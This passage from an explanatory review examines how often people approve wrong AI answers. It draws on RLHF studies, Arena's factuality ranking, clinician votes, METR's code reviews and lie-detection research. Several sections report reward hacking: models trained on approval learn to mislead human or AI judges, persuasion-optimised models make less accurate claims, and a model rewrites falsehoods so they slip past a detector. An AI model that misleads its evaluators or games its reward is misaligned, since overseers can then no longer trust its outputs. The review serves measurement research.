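Chandna and colleagues changed several things at once, so they did another run that kept the new model and instructions but cut text from the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the passages mattered. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original code. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the model or the instructions also contributed. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. A rising reward with flat accuracy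 can still mean a widening gap between approval and correctness, which is what Wen and colleagues reported.

The control trained on true correctness complicates the critique if it used the same shortened passages. That model learned something about which option was right, so the cuts would not have made learning impossible.

The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the repaired model's remaining wrong answers. F could have risen among the 28% the model still got wrong even as its accuracy improved, as happened with the invented release 2.

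An earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They consider intention a matter of degree, and still regard the model's misleading of human raters as unintended.

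The defence fits poorly with the original paper, which presents its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not discuss the cuts. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave the language model part of it. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research cited as a precedent had help, including a tool that verified quotations. A hurried person with the passage open can also search it for a quoted line, which the reward model could not do.

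The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. Even with the full passages, raters approved many more arguments for the same wrong options after the model's training. The reading experiment shows that this can happen when a model cannot find the answer and its judge cannot check it. It does not show how often ordinary RLHF causes this, and the size of the rise is a poor predictor of the effect in other models.

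The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. No later study appears to have fixed either task and repeated the human ratings.

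### Complete questions and delayed outcomes

A more recent experiment avoids the problem of missing text, though it uses an AI judge instead of human raters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, the reward was the judge's approval rate across those eight verdicts. The judge saw the whole problem and the visible solution, and it could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

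Accuracy on new problems first rose to about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. Approval can therefore rise while correctness falls even when the judge isn't missing any information. In this case, it was enough that the judge made systematic mistakes and the model trained against it for a long time.

When a second player criticised each solution before the verdict, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at about 75%. Training on the verified answers reached 77%. But this depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. Kenton and colleagues used no human raters, so their results support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be on people.

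*RLHS* (2025) tested models with human users in a simulated marketplace. People who used a model trained on immediate feedback gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.74, which fell to 2.65 once they learned how things had turned out. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the benefit they received. For a model whose training feedback took simulated outcomes into account, the correlation was significant and satisfaction after the outcome averaged 3.71. Satisfaction does not measure correctness, but the drop shows that people can rate a model highly before they know the outcome and be less satisfied afterwards.

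In a marketplace test, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that more than 80% of answers received the top evaluator rating after RLHF. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common.

### Training for warmth and persuasion

Two other studies trained models to have different effects on people and then checked the accuracy of what the models said. Neither study measured how much people approved of the answers it checked, so G cannot be calculated from them.

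*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports an experiment on five models, including GPT-4o. The researchers rewrote the model's replies in about 1,600 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained the five models to imitate the new replies. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% on factual and medical questions, and the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

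The extra errors seem to come from the warmth training rather than from retraining in general. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem. However, this training imitated written examples and used no human ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a fall in correctness, but it is unknown whether people noticed the extra errors. If approval had stayed level, the gap between approval and correctness would have widened by the same 7 points.

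*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) recorded the opinions of almost 77,000 people in the UK before and after they discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, and at each turn they sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. With open Llama models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations increased accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

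In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models were more persuasive when their conversations contained more checkable claims, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Participants reported their opinions on political statements and were not asked which claims were true. If raters had a fixed time limit, each extra claim in such answers would leave them less time to check the others.

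## What have comparisons across released models found?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained their own models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues instead put questions with known answers to 32 released models and asked people to judge some of the answers. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its newest GPT model is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But it shows that older models often gave no answer at all, a problem that any comparison across releases has to deal with.

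### From non-answers to wrong answers

Ten of the models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions and reformatting information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers phrased every question in 15 ways and used simple text-matching rules to score about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The avoidant category included refusals, hedges and output that gave no answer.

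Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions, were right more often. They also avoided questions far less, but wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. In the GPT series, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, rose a little with GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was smaller in LLaMA.

RLHF cannot fully explain the shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly. The same shift appeared in versions of six BLOOM models that had extra training on examples of many tasks, without any human ratings. Among the raw models, trained only to continue text, larger ones also gave wrong answers more often.

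The raw models avoided questions mostly by producing text that nobody could read as an answer, and little of this avoidance was caution. The later models avoided fewer questions, and when they did avoid one, they more often replied with some form of "I don't know", though not consistently.

This matters for the gap because raters will reject gibberish. Suppose an older release gives 40% right answers, 20% wrong answers and 40% gibberish, while a newer one gives 60% right and 40% wrong. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 30% of the wrong ones and none of the gibberish. If gibberish counts as wrong, F triples from 10% to 30% and the gap grows from two points to six, even though raters are just as good at spotting real wrong answers. A comparison across releases therefore needs to count non-answers separately, or F will rise simply because the newer model attempts more questions.

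Zhou and colleagues collected human judgments that could have settled whether the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. Online participants, mostly non-experts, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers. The researchers' press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, adds that people often accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognised as difficult.

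However, the paper reports these mistakes by question difficulty and not by model, so the results do not show whether GPT-4's wrong answers fooled more people than GPT-3's. The mistakes were rare enough for the researchers to consider human checking safe only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. The researchers have published the participants' responses, so someone could calculate F for each model if the records identify which model wrote each answer, but there may be too few judgments per model to conclude much.

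A breakdown by model would also have to account for question difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones, so the two models made their errors on different mixes of questions.

According to the press release, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, still failed on easy questions and did not reliably decline to answer when they should have. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard has since found a similar change in answers about the news, with chatbots answering where they had once refused. Some chatbots confused Russian propaganda sites with the long-established newspapers whose names the sites imitate.

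### Arena's factuality ranking

A much larger and more recent comparison comes from the ranking that Arena introduced on 14 July 2026, which adds factual accuracy to users' votes. It works as follows:

1. Arena draws a random sample of its comparisons between two models' answers. It extracts the individual claims from each answer and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, while a claim that the president is doing a good job does not.
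2. Several search agents, AI systems that look for evidence online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates to agree with a set of verified annotations.
3. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer, giving p₁ and p₂, and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−((p₁ − p₂)/τ)), where τ is a constant. A result near 1 is a clear win for the first answer, and 0.5 is a tie.
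4. When Arena fits its Bradley–Terry ratings to both kinds of result, factuality has a weight of 25% by default and the votes have the rest.

Arena has checked over 2 million claims this way, drawn from about 130,000 comparisons of ordinary chat answers and 40,000 comparisons of answers by models with web search. Chat answers contained five checkable claims on average, and search answers contained nearly ten. About 87% of the claims in chat answers were true, as were 89% of those in search answers. Claims were most often true in mathematics and least often true in legal and government matters.

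Arena compared its ranking by votes alone with its ranking by factuality alone, which it gets by changing the weight on factuality from 25% to 0% or 100%. The two have only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on factuality rises. OpenAI's and Grok's models tend to gain points or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tend to lose points or hold steady.

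Preference ratings have risen over time for nearly all providers, but only OpenAI's models have also become steadily more factual. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than Grok 4, though later versions have recovered. Meta's Muse Spark improved greatly between versions but still trails the leaders. The factuality of Anthropic's and Google's flagship models has barely changed in a year. Google's most factual models are still the old Gemini 2.5 series. No Anthropic Opus model was more factual than Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, until Opus 4.8.

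### Why the two rankings do not give the gap

If votes stood for approval and factuality for correctness, these trends would mean a widening gap at several companies. Neither substitution works well.

The share of true claims in an answer does not measure whether the answer is right. An answer that names the wrong capital of a country and adds four true facts about the city scores 80%. An answer that is right on the main point can lose marks for getting a date wrong that nobody asked about. Arena describes its own checking as "very pedantic". If errors were independent, an answer with five claims, each 87% likely to be true, would be error-free about half the time. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real figure should be higher, but a correctness rate cannot be calculated from the fact that 87% of claims are true.

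Averaging also favours padding. An answer with one false claim among five scores 80%. Adding five true claims raises the score to 90%, so the longer answer would rank as more factual than the shorter one despite containing the same error.

Arena's factuality rating doesn't penalize abstaining. If only one of two answers makes checkable claims, that answer ties when the claims are true overall and loses when they are false. If neither makes any, Arena leaves the comparison out. A model that never made a checkable claim could therefore never lose on factuality, even though its correctness rate on factual questions would be zero. Arena relies on votes to penalize unhelpful answers, which is reasonable for a combined ranking. But the shift Zhou and colleagues observed, from gibberish to attempted answers, could lower a model's factuality rating even while its correctness rose.

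The checkers are themselves AI models, and their mistakes may affect some providers more than others. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The bias may be smaller here, because checking a claim against web pages is a different task from choosing a favourite answer. But Arena counts a claim as true if credible online sources support it, so the search agents have to decide which sources are credible, and NewsGuard found that chatbots make mistakes at this step. When nearly nine claims in ten are true, a checker that was a few points more lenient towards one company's style of claim could produce much of a difference between companies.

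The two ratings are also in different units. Arena sets τ so that the factuality results vary as much as the votes do. A smaller τ would make every contest more decisive and spread the factuality ratings further apart. So the ratings can't establish how much faster preference rose than factuality, either as a ratio or in points. But changing the scale should not change the direction of either trend, so the ratings still support the finding that later models from some companies win more votes without doing better on factuality.

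Even that finding has several possible explanations. A vote can reward relevance, depth, clarity or tone, and later models may have improved at all of these. If the leading models differ little in accuracy, voters will mostly choose between them on other grounds, so the correlation would be weak even if voters were never fooled. Higher preference ratings also do not show that people accept more answers as right. They may accept fewer, since Arena's voters have become harsher over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

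Arena's data could support a more direct test, because each audited comparison has both a vote and a factuality result for the same two answers. Arena could take the pairs in which only one answer contained a clearly false claim and report, for each release, how often voters chose that answer. A steady rise in that rate, among answers of similar length and on similar topics, would be stronger evidence than two separate rankings that errors are becoming more convincing.

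### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

The medical comparisons by Elhassan and colleagues test whether votes track accuracy more closely when the raters are experts. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on answers by 13 models to about 9,200 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They also gave over 376,000 ratings on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, using a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers counted a rating of −1 or below as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead or cause harm.

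The results for seven of the models show how loosely preference and failure rates are related:

| Model | Preference strength | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Rated on images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.4% | 18.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 5.1% | 7.2% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 12.3% | 14.5% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 26.3% | 14.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 37.5% | 15.6% | Yes |
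| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 0.0% | 6.8% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 35.4% | 15.7% | Yes |

Clinicians liked GPT-OSS best, although it had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of any model in the study. Llama 3.3 was among the least preferred models and had one of the lowest rates of these failures. One of the paper's figures gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation calculated from the paper's table of twelve models is about −0.06. The table therefore supports the claim that preference is a poor guide to safety, but it does not show that clinicians systematically prefer either more dangerous or safer models.

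The table contains two pairs of successive releases from the same companies, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. In both pairs, preference rose and accuracy failures fell by more than 20 points. The apparent improvement in both measures may largely reflect easier questions, because clinicians judged the older model in each pair partly on medical images, including heart traces (ECGs), and the newer one only on text. On ECG questions, 87% of accuracy ratings were failures. All five models with image tasks had accuracy failure rates above 25%, and all seven without them were below 19%. Elhassan and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly.

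Small samples are another problem. The confidence interval for Llama 3.3's mean accuracy score reaches 2.32 on a scale that ends at 2, which suggests that the model received very few ratings. Its failure rate of zero therefore deserves little weight.

Comparing individual votes is more informative because the same clinician judged both answers to the same prompt. The harmlessness results resemble the accuracy results described earlier. Clinicians gave 4.0% of votes to the answer they had rated as more harmful, and 46.0% to one they had rated no safer than the other. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. Votes that contradicted the ratings were rare, so clinicians mostly were not voting for answers they believed to be dangerous.

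The researchers then tried to predict the votes from different features of the answers. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher means a better fit). They call the first group surface features, but completeness seems to be more than that, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous. The two groups overlap so much that the small difference between them is weak evidence about whether style affects votes more than substance does.

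Winning answers were longer on average than losing ones. The rank correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.62 among shorter responses but 0.01 among longer ones. About half of the ratings of longer responses were accuracy failures, compared with 24% for shorter ones. Long responses may be more common in difficult cases, so this does not prove that length hides errors, but it does suggest that votes are the worst guide to accuracy for models that write long answers.

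The study still cannot provide a correctness rate, because the prompts have no independent answer key. A clinician who misses an error will probably vote for the answer and rate it as accurate, so if a release's errors were harder to notice, its measured failure rate would fall. The data can show when clinicians knowingly prefer a weaker answer, but F concerns the errors they do not notice. Clinicians also agreed less about accuracy than about most other criteria, so a single clinician's rating is a weak substitute for a verified answer.

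### Looking for a repeated protocol

No published study appears to have asked each new release the same verified questions, shown the answers to comparable raters and reported F each time. Some recent studies cover several models or rounds but change something essential from one to the next.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, ran three rounds of human evaluation with several models. They report that errors shifted from plain factual mistakes to distortions hidden by fluent writing and plausible citations, and that evaluators relied more on appearance as the tasks became denser. These findings are consistent with approval rising faster than correctness, but the researchers deliberately made the tasks harder and changed the rating forms from round to round, so the tasks, the forms or the evaluators' fatigue could explain the shift as easily as the models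 could.

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were almost equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Each model had its own questions and participants, so this similarity is not evidence of a trend.

The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared many more models. Among models the researchers had given the same chat training, larger ones were reliably more accurate. Accuracy varied widely among the leading companies' models, which differ in training as well as size. So a developer's choices after the initial training can offset the gains from scale. But the study did not collect people's verdicts on the claims, so it cannot show whether approval followed accuracy.

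### Code that passes tests but fails review

The comparison closest to a repeated protocol is in programming. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave experienced software maintainers patches that five models had written for the same set of problems. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, where a patch counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. The models ranged from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025.

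Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, without knowing who or what had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency.

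Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Approval was therefore far lower than correctness, the opposite of what happened in the experiments with hurried raters. Acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error on that difference is 5.5 points, and METR calls the evidence weak. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not state of the art on the benchmark when released, cuts the difference to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the trend was reversed.

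The slower rise could have occurred even if maintainers had become no harder to please and the patches no worse. Suppose maintainers accept 40% of the patches that pass the tests and none of those that fail. The earlier formula then reduces to G = −C·(1 − T), or −0.6·C. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so the unadjusted gap would widen from −19 to −40 points.

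Approval also depended on more than correctness. Maintainers rejected many working patches because the code was verbose or broke the project's conventions, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on this than the Claude models. In other cases, maintainers said that a patch that had passed the tests did not fix the problem or broke other code, so either the maintainer was wrong or the tests had missed a fault. These cases were more frequent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the tests were wrong, the newer model's true correctness rate was lower than its score, and some of the apparent disagreement between approval and correctness arose because correctness was measured inaccurately.

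The study has the least evidence about wrong patches. Maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests but only 31 that had failed, and METR's main results assume they would have rejected the other failed patches. The 31 patches covered 27 problems, and a maintainer accepted a failed patch on only one of them. That is a false approval rate of about 4%, but with 27 cases the 95% Wilson interval runs from roughly 1% to 18%. METR also treats the accepted patch as valid and wrongly failed by the tests, so the maintainer may not have made a mistake. Having maintainers review the remaining failed patches without seeing the test results would give a usable F for each of the five models on the same tasks.

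## How well can people tell a false answer from a true one?

The false approval rates measured so far range from about 4%, for software maintainers reviewing code, to 70%, for hurried readers. Whether a given rate is high depends on how well people usually recognise falsehoods. Most of the research concerns lies told by other people, and its best-known figure is 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

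### How lie-detection experiments work

In these experiments, people called senders make true and false statements. Other people, the receivers, watch, hear or read the statements and decide which are lies. The receivers are mostly students who have never met the senders. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 receivers, the people who judge whether a sender is lying. In a typical experiment, 41 receivers judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute each. The analysis left out experiments in which receivers had been trained, used equipment such as polygraphs, or already knew the sender.

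On average, receivers judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If believing a statement counts as approving it, T was 0.61 and F was 0.53. The average d′ was 0.24, close to the roughly 0.3 for people judging AI answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

The results varied little. No group averaged more than 73% correct, and professionals such as police officers did no better than others at judging the same statements. Groups differed more in how suspicious they were than in how well they told lies from truths, so those that caught more lies tended to disbelieve more truths.

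*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later meta-analyses that help to explain the low accuracy. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) concluded that people mostly look for the right signs, but the signs are weak. The other, published in 2026, found that 3,653 machine-learning models trained to detect lies from wording were 74.4% accurate on average. Statements therefore seem to contain more evidence than people use, although the models had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

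### Truth bias and the truth default

*Truth bias* is the tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true. Researchers measure it as the share of statements people judge to be true, and count anything above 50% as bias (*Reasoning Isn't Enough*, 2025). Bond and DePaulo found that people judged about 56% of statements to be true. AI judges can have a similar weakness. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 were good at recognizing true statements but poor at recognizing deceptive ones.

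Truth bias is measured by the share of statements people judge true, which is the same as the approval rate. Comparing that share with 50% makes sense only when half the statements are true. If a model is right 90% of the time and raters approve 80% of its answers, the raters count as truth-biased even though they approve too few. The approval–correctness gap avoids this problem by comparing the approval rate with the share of answers that are correct.

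The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the bias with *truth-default theory*. He argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. This usually serves them well because most communication is honest, but it leaves them open to occasional deceit.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, adds that people who have no reason to think about deception catch almost no lies. In his favourite example, a research assistant poses as another participant in an experiment, and the real participants almost never suspect it. Asking people whether a statement is true gives them a reason to be suspicious, so the 54% figure describes people who know they should be looking for lies. Raters of AI answers are also given a reason to be suspicious, so people using a chatbot for everyday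 questions may accept more wrong answers than any rating study finds.

### Why accuracy depends on the share of true statements

Because people recognise truths more often than lies, their overall accuracy rises with the share of truths. The Park–Levine model, named after Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park, calculates it as the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. In the notation used for AI answers,

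accuracy = C·T + (1 − C)·(1 − F)

With Bond and DePaulo's figures and 90% true statements, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.47, or about 60%. The same T and F give these results for other shares:

| True statements | Accuracy | Statements believed | Gap, G | Accuracy of believing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 54% | +44 points | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 57% | +7 points | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | −30 points | 90% |

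Raters' accuracy can therefore rise from one release to the next simply because the model is right more often. If 90% of statements were true, someone who believed all of them would be far more accurate than these receivers but would catch no falsehoods.

Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose linearly with that share, as the model predicts, both for people taking part in the conversation and for observers.

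The equation is arithmetic. The testable claim is that T and F stay constant as the share of truths changes. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* describes a dispute over this claim with supporters of a rival theory, who hold that people do respond to whether others are being honest. Bond and DePaulo caution that such estimates assume people are no more suspicious where lying is common. Their data cannot settle whether that is true, because 343 of their 384 groups judged equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses those data and considers what the even split implies.

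Another theory, described by Stel and van Dijk (2021) in *Response*, is that people adapt by using reliable clues when they have them and otherwise guessing based on how often others are honest. If people judge AI the same way, a model's reputation for being right could raise F even if its wrong answers were no more convincing than before.

Making raters more suspicious would not necessarily help. Levine reports that people warned about deception catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, so their overall accuracy stays the same. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reports that people who squinted to induce distrust rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this result because behaviours such as blinking are too weakly related to lying, in either direction, to mislead people so badly. Stel and van Dijk reply that distrust differs from suspicion and that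 their participants relied partly on hand movements, which do relate to lying in the opposite way to what participants assumed. The result has little bearing on written answers because the participants judged only non-verbal behaviour.

### Is 54% the right baseline for AI answers?

A rater has to decide whether an AI answer is correct, which is different from detecting a lie, where the question is whether the speaker believes what they are saying. Someone who could detect every lie might still accept a wrong answer that wasn't a lie.

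What people think of a source's motives also affects whether they believe it. In experiments covered by PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, people rated the same statements as most truthful when they supposedly came from an average person, less truthful when they came from a "bullshitter", and least truthful when they came from a liar. If a study calls the model an expert assistant in one round and an error-prone chatbot in the next, the description alone could change the approval rate.

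Written answers also lack a face and a voice, but this does not seem to matter much. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and did worse only with silent video. A statement's internal consistency may matter more. Across three experiments, *The Source of the Truth Bias* found that the decline in truth bias did not depend on how much time people had to think. A fourth experiment supported the idea that people believe statements that seem internally consistent. This fits the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which greater consistency helped make wrong answers convincing.

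The largest difference is that raters can often check an answer, while receivers in lie-detection experiments had to decide on the spot without gathering evidence. Bond and DePaulo cite research showing that people outside the laboratory usually discover lies days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or other people. Levine therefore expects much higher accuracy when people can compare a statement with known facts.

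Raters' accuracy on AI answers varies too much between experiments for 54% to serve as a general baseline. It fell as low as 41.5% in the experiment by Wen and colleagues and was above 80% in a recent experiment on checking aids, described below.

### Judging AI-written falsehoods

People can also be biased towards disbelief. For *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked 504 people to judge whether news items were real or fake. They correctly judged 75.1% of the fake items written by AI and 65.8% of the legitimate ones. That gives an F of 25% and a T of 66%, so participants discriminated much better than the receivers in lie-detection experiments and leaned towards rejection. Asking people to look for fake news may have made them suspicious. The fake items may also have been easier to spot than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, and the models that wrote them were old. The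 newest OpenAI model was GPT-4o.

Judgments that took more than 34 seconds were correct 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. Accuracy on fake news fell from about 71% in the first ten judgments to 61% in judgments 21 to 30. Both findings are exploratory. Participants chose how long to spend and when to stop, so the slower judgments may have come from more careful people, and those who continued may have differed from those who stopped early.

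*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a second paper from the same platform, reports that people could not tell AI-written news from human-written news. A person could fail at this and still do well at recognising whether news is true. The evidence is also thin, because about 98% of the items were AI-written, which would leave only around 50 judgments of human writing. The two papers' results differ on whether people more familiar with fake news are better at spotting it. The correlation between familiarity and accuracy was 0.29 in this paper and below 0.12 in the other.

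The participants fell into two groups, one that distrusted most items and one that trusted most of them. This result is more useful for rating studies because if a new round of ratings happened to include more of the trusting people, approval would rise without any change in the answers.

Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite statements to change how an automated lie detector classified them. The model made false statements pass as true in 90.6% of cases, compared with 52.7% for people. People made true statements look false in 52.2% of cases, compared with only 4.2% for the model.

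Even when the researchers asked the model only to paraphrase and didn't mention deception, 35.4% of the false statements passed as true on the first attempt. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the experiment used only statements that the detector had already classified correctly with high confidence. The detector was also software, so these figures don't directly measure how well people can tell true from false. But they suggest that rewriting can remove signs of falsehood even when nobody asks for that.

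### Which checking aids help?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of helping people check AI answers. They split 162 members of the US public into three equal groups, and each person judged 15 answers about three articles on endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles, another saw the three paragraphs that most closely matched each answer, and the third read an AI-written explanation of each answer.

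If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, the reported acceptance and accuracy determine both T and F, and F equals (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3)/0.6.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted, T | 91% | 84% | 98% |
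| Wrong answers accepted, F | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with AI explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. They also accepted nearly every right answer, which offset those errors, so the explanations mainly made people more willing to approve answers.

The Park–Levine equation shows how misleading overall accuracy could become with a better model. If the model were right 95% of the time and T and F stayed the same, people with AI explanations would be 95% accurate and people with the full article 90%. AI explanations would appear to be the best aid, even though people who had them would accept false answers most often.

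The harm came mainly from answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. For these answers, AI explanations raised acceptance and lowered accuracy compared with the full article. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. Irons and colleagues' comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

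The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the explaining model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one, but participants believed that a second AI was checking whether the answer was correct. A model asked to argue both sides might have misled them less. The low F for the other two aids may also be an underestimate, because the researchers excluded responses from people who had not used the aid. They also had to create the wrong answers deliberately, since the original model had answered all 15 questions correctly.

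### Three baselines to collect

Since accuracy depends so much on the conditions, a study should measure its own baselines. It can randomly assign raters to three groups and give each group the same answers:

- **Without sources:** Raters see only the question and the answer, within a time limit. Their F measures how convincing wrong answers look on their own.
- **With sources:** Raters have the same time limit but can consult the relevant documents or search for evidence. Their F shows how many errors survive a quick check.
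- **With sources and no time limit:** Their F shows how many errors these raters miss even when they can check as long as they like.

Suppose F is 60% when raters have no sources, 35% when they have sources, and 10% when they have no time limit. If only the figure without sources rises with the next release, its wrong answers look more convincing, but checking still catches as many of them as before. If only the figure with sources rises, that would suggest errors take longer to find. If the figure without a time limit rises too, extra time no longer makes up the difference, and users who check carefully are also at greater risk. Each group also needs to judge right answers, because raters could get a low F by rejecting everything.

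Raters without a time limit should be paid for the time they take, or they will have a reason to hurry. Researchers should also record how long each judgment took and whether the rater opened the sources, since raters who can check them may not. Any AI-written explanation belongs in a separate fourth group. If the explaining model changed between releases, F could rise because of the explanations instead of the answers.

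## Which raters should judge the answers?

On the same set of answers, specialists' approval may match correctness almost exactly while lay people's approval is far above it. A single average over all raters doesn't show this difference. Since the correctness rate is the same for every group, the overall gap between approval and correctness is the average of the groups' gaps, weighted by their numbers of ratings. If specialists have a gap of zero, lay people have a gap of ten points, and both groups supply equal numbers of ratings, the reported gap is five points, which describes neither group. If lay people supply 80% of the ratings in the next round, the gap rises to eight points even though nobody's judgment has changed.

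### A crossed design

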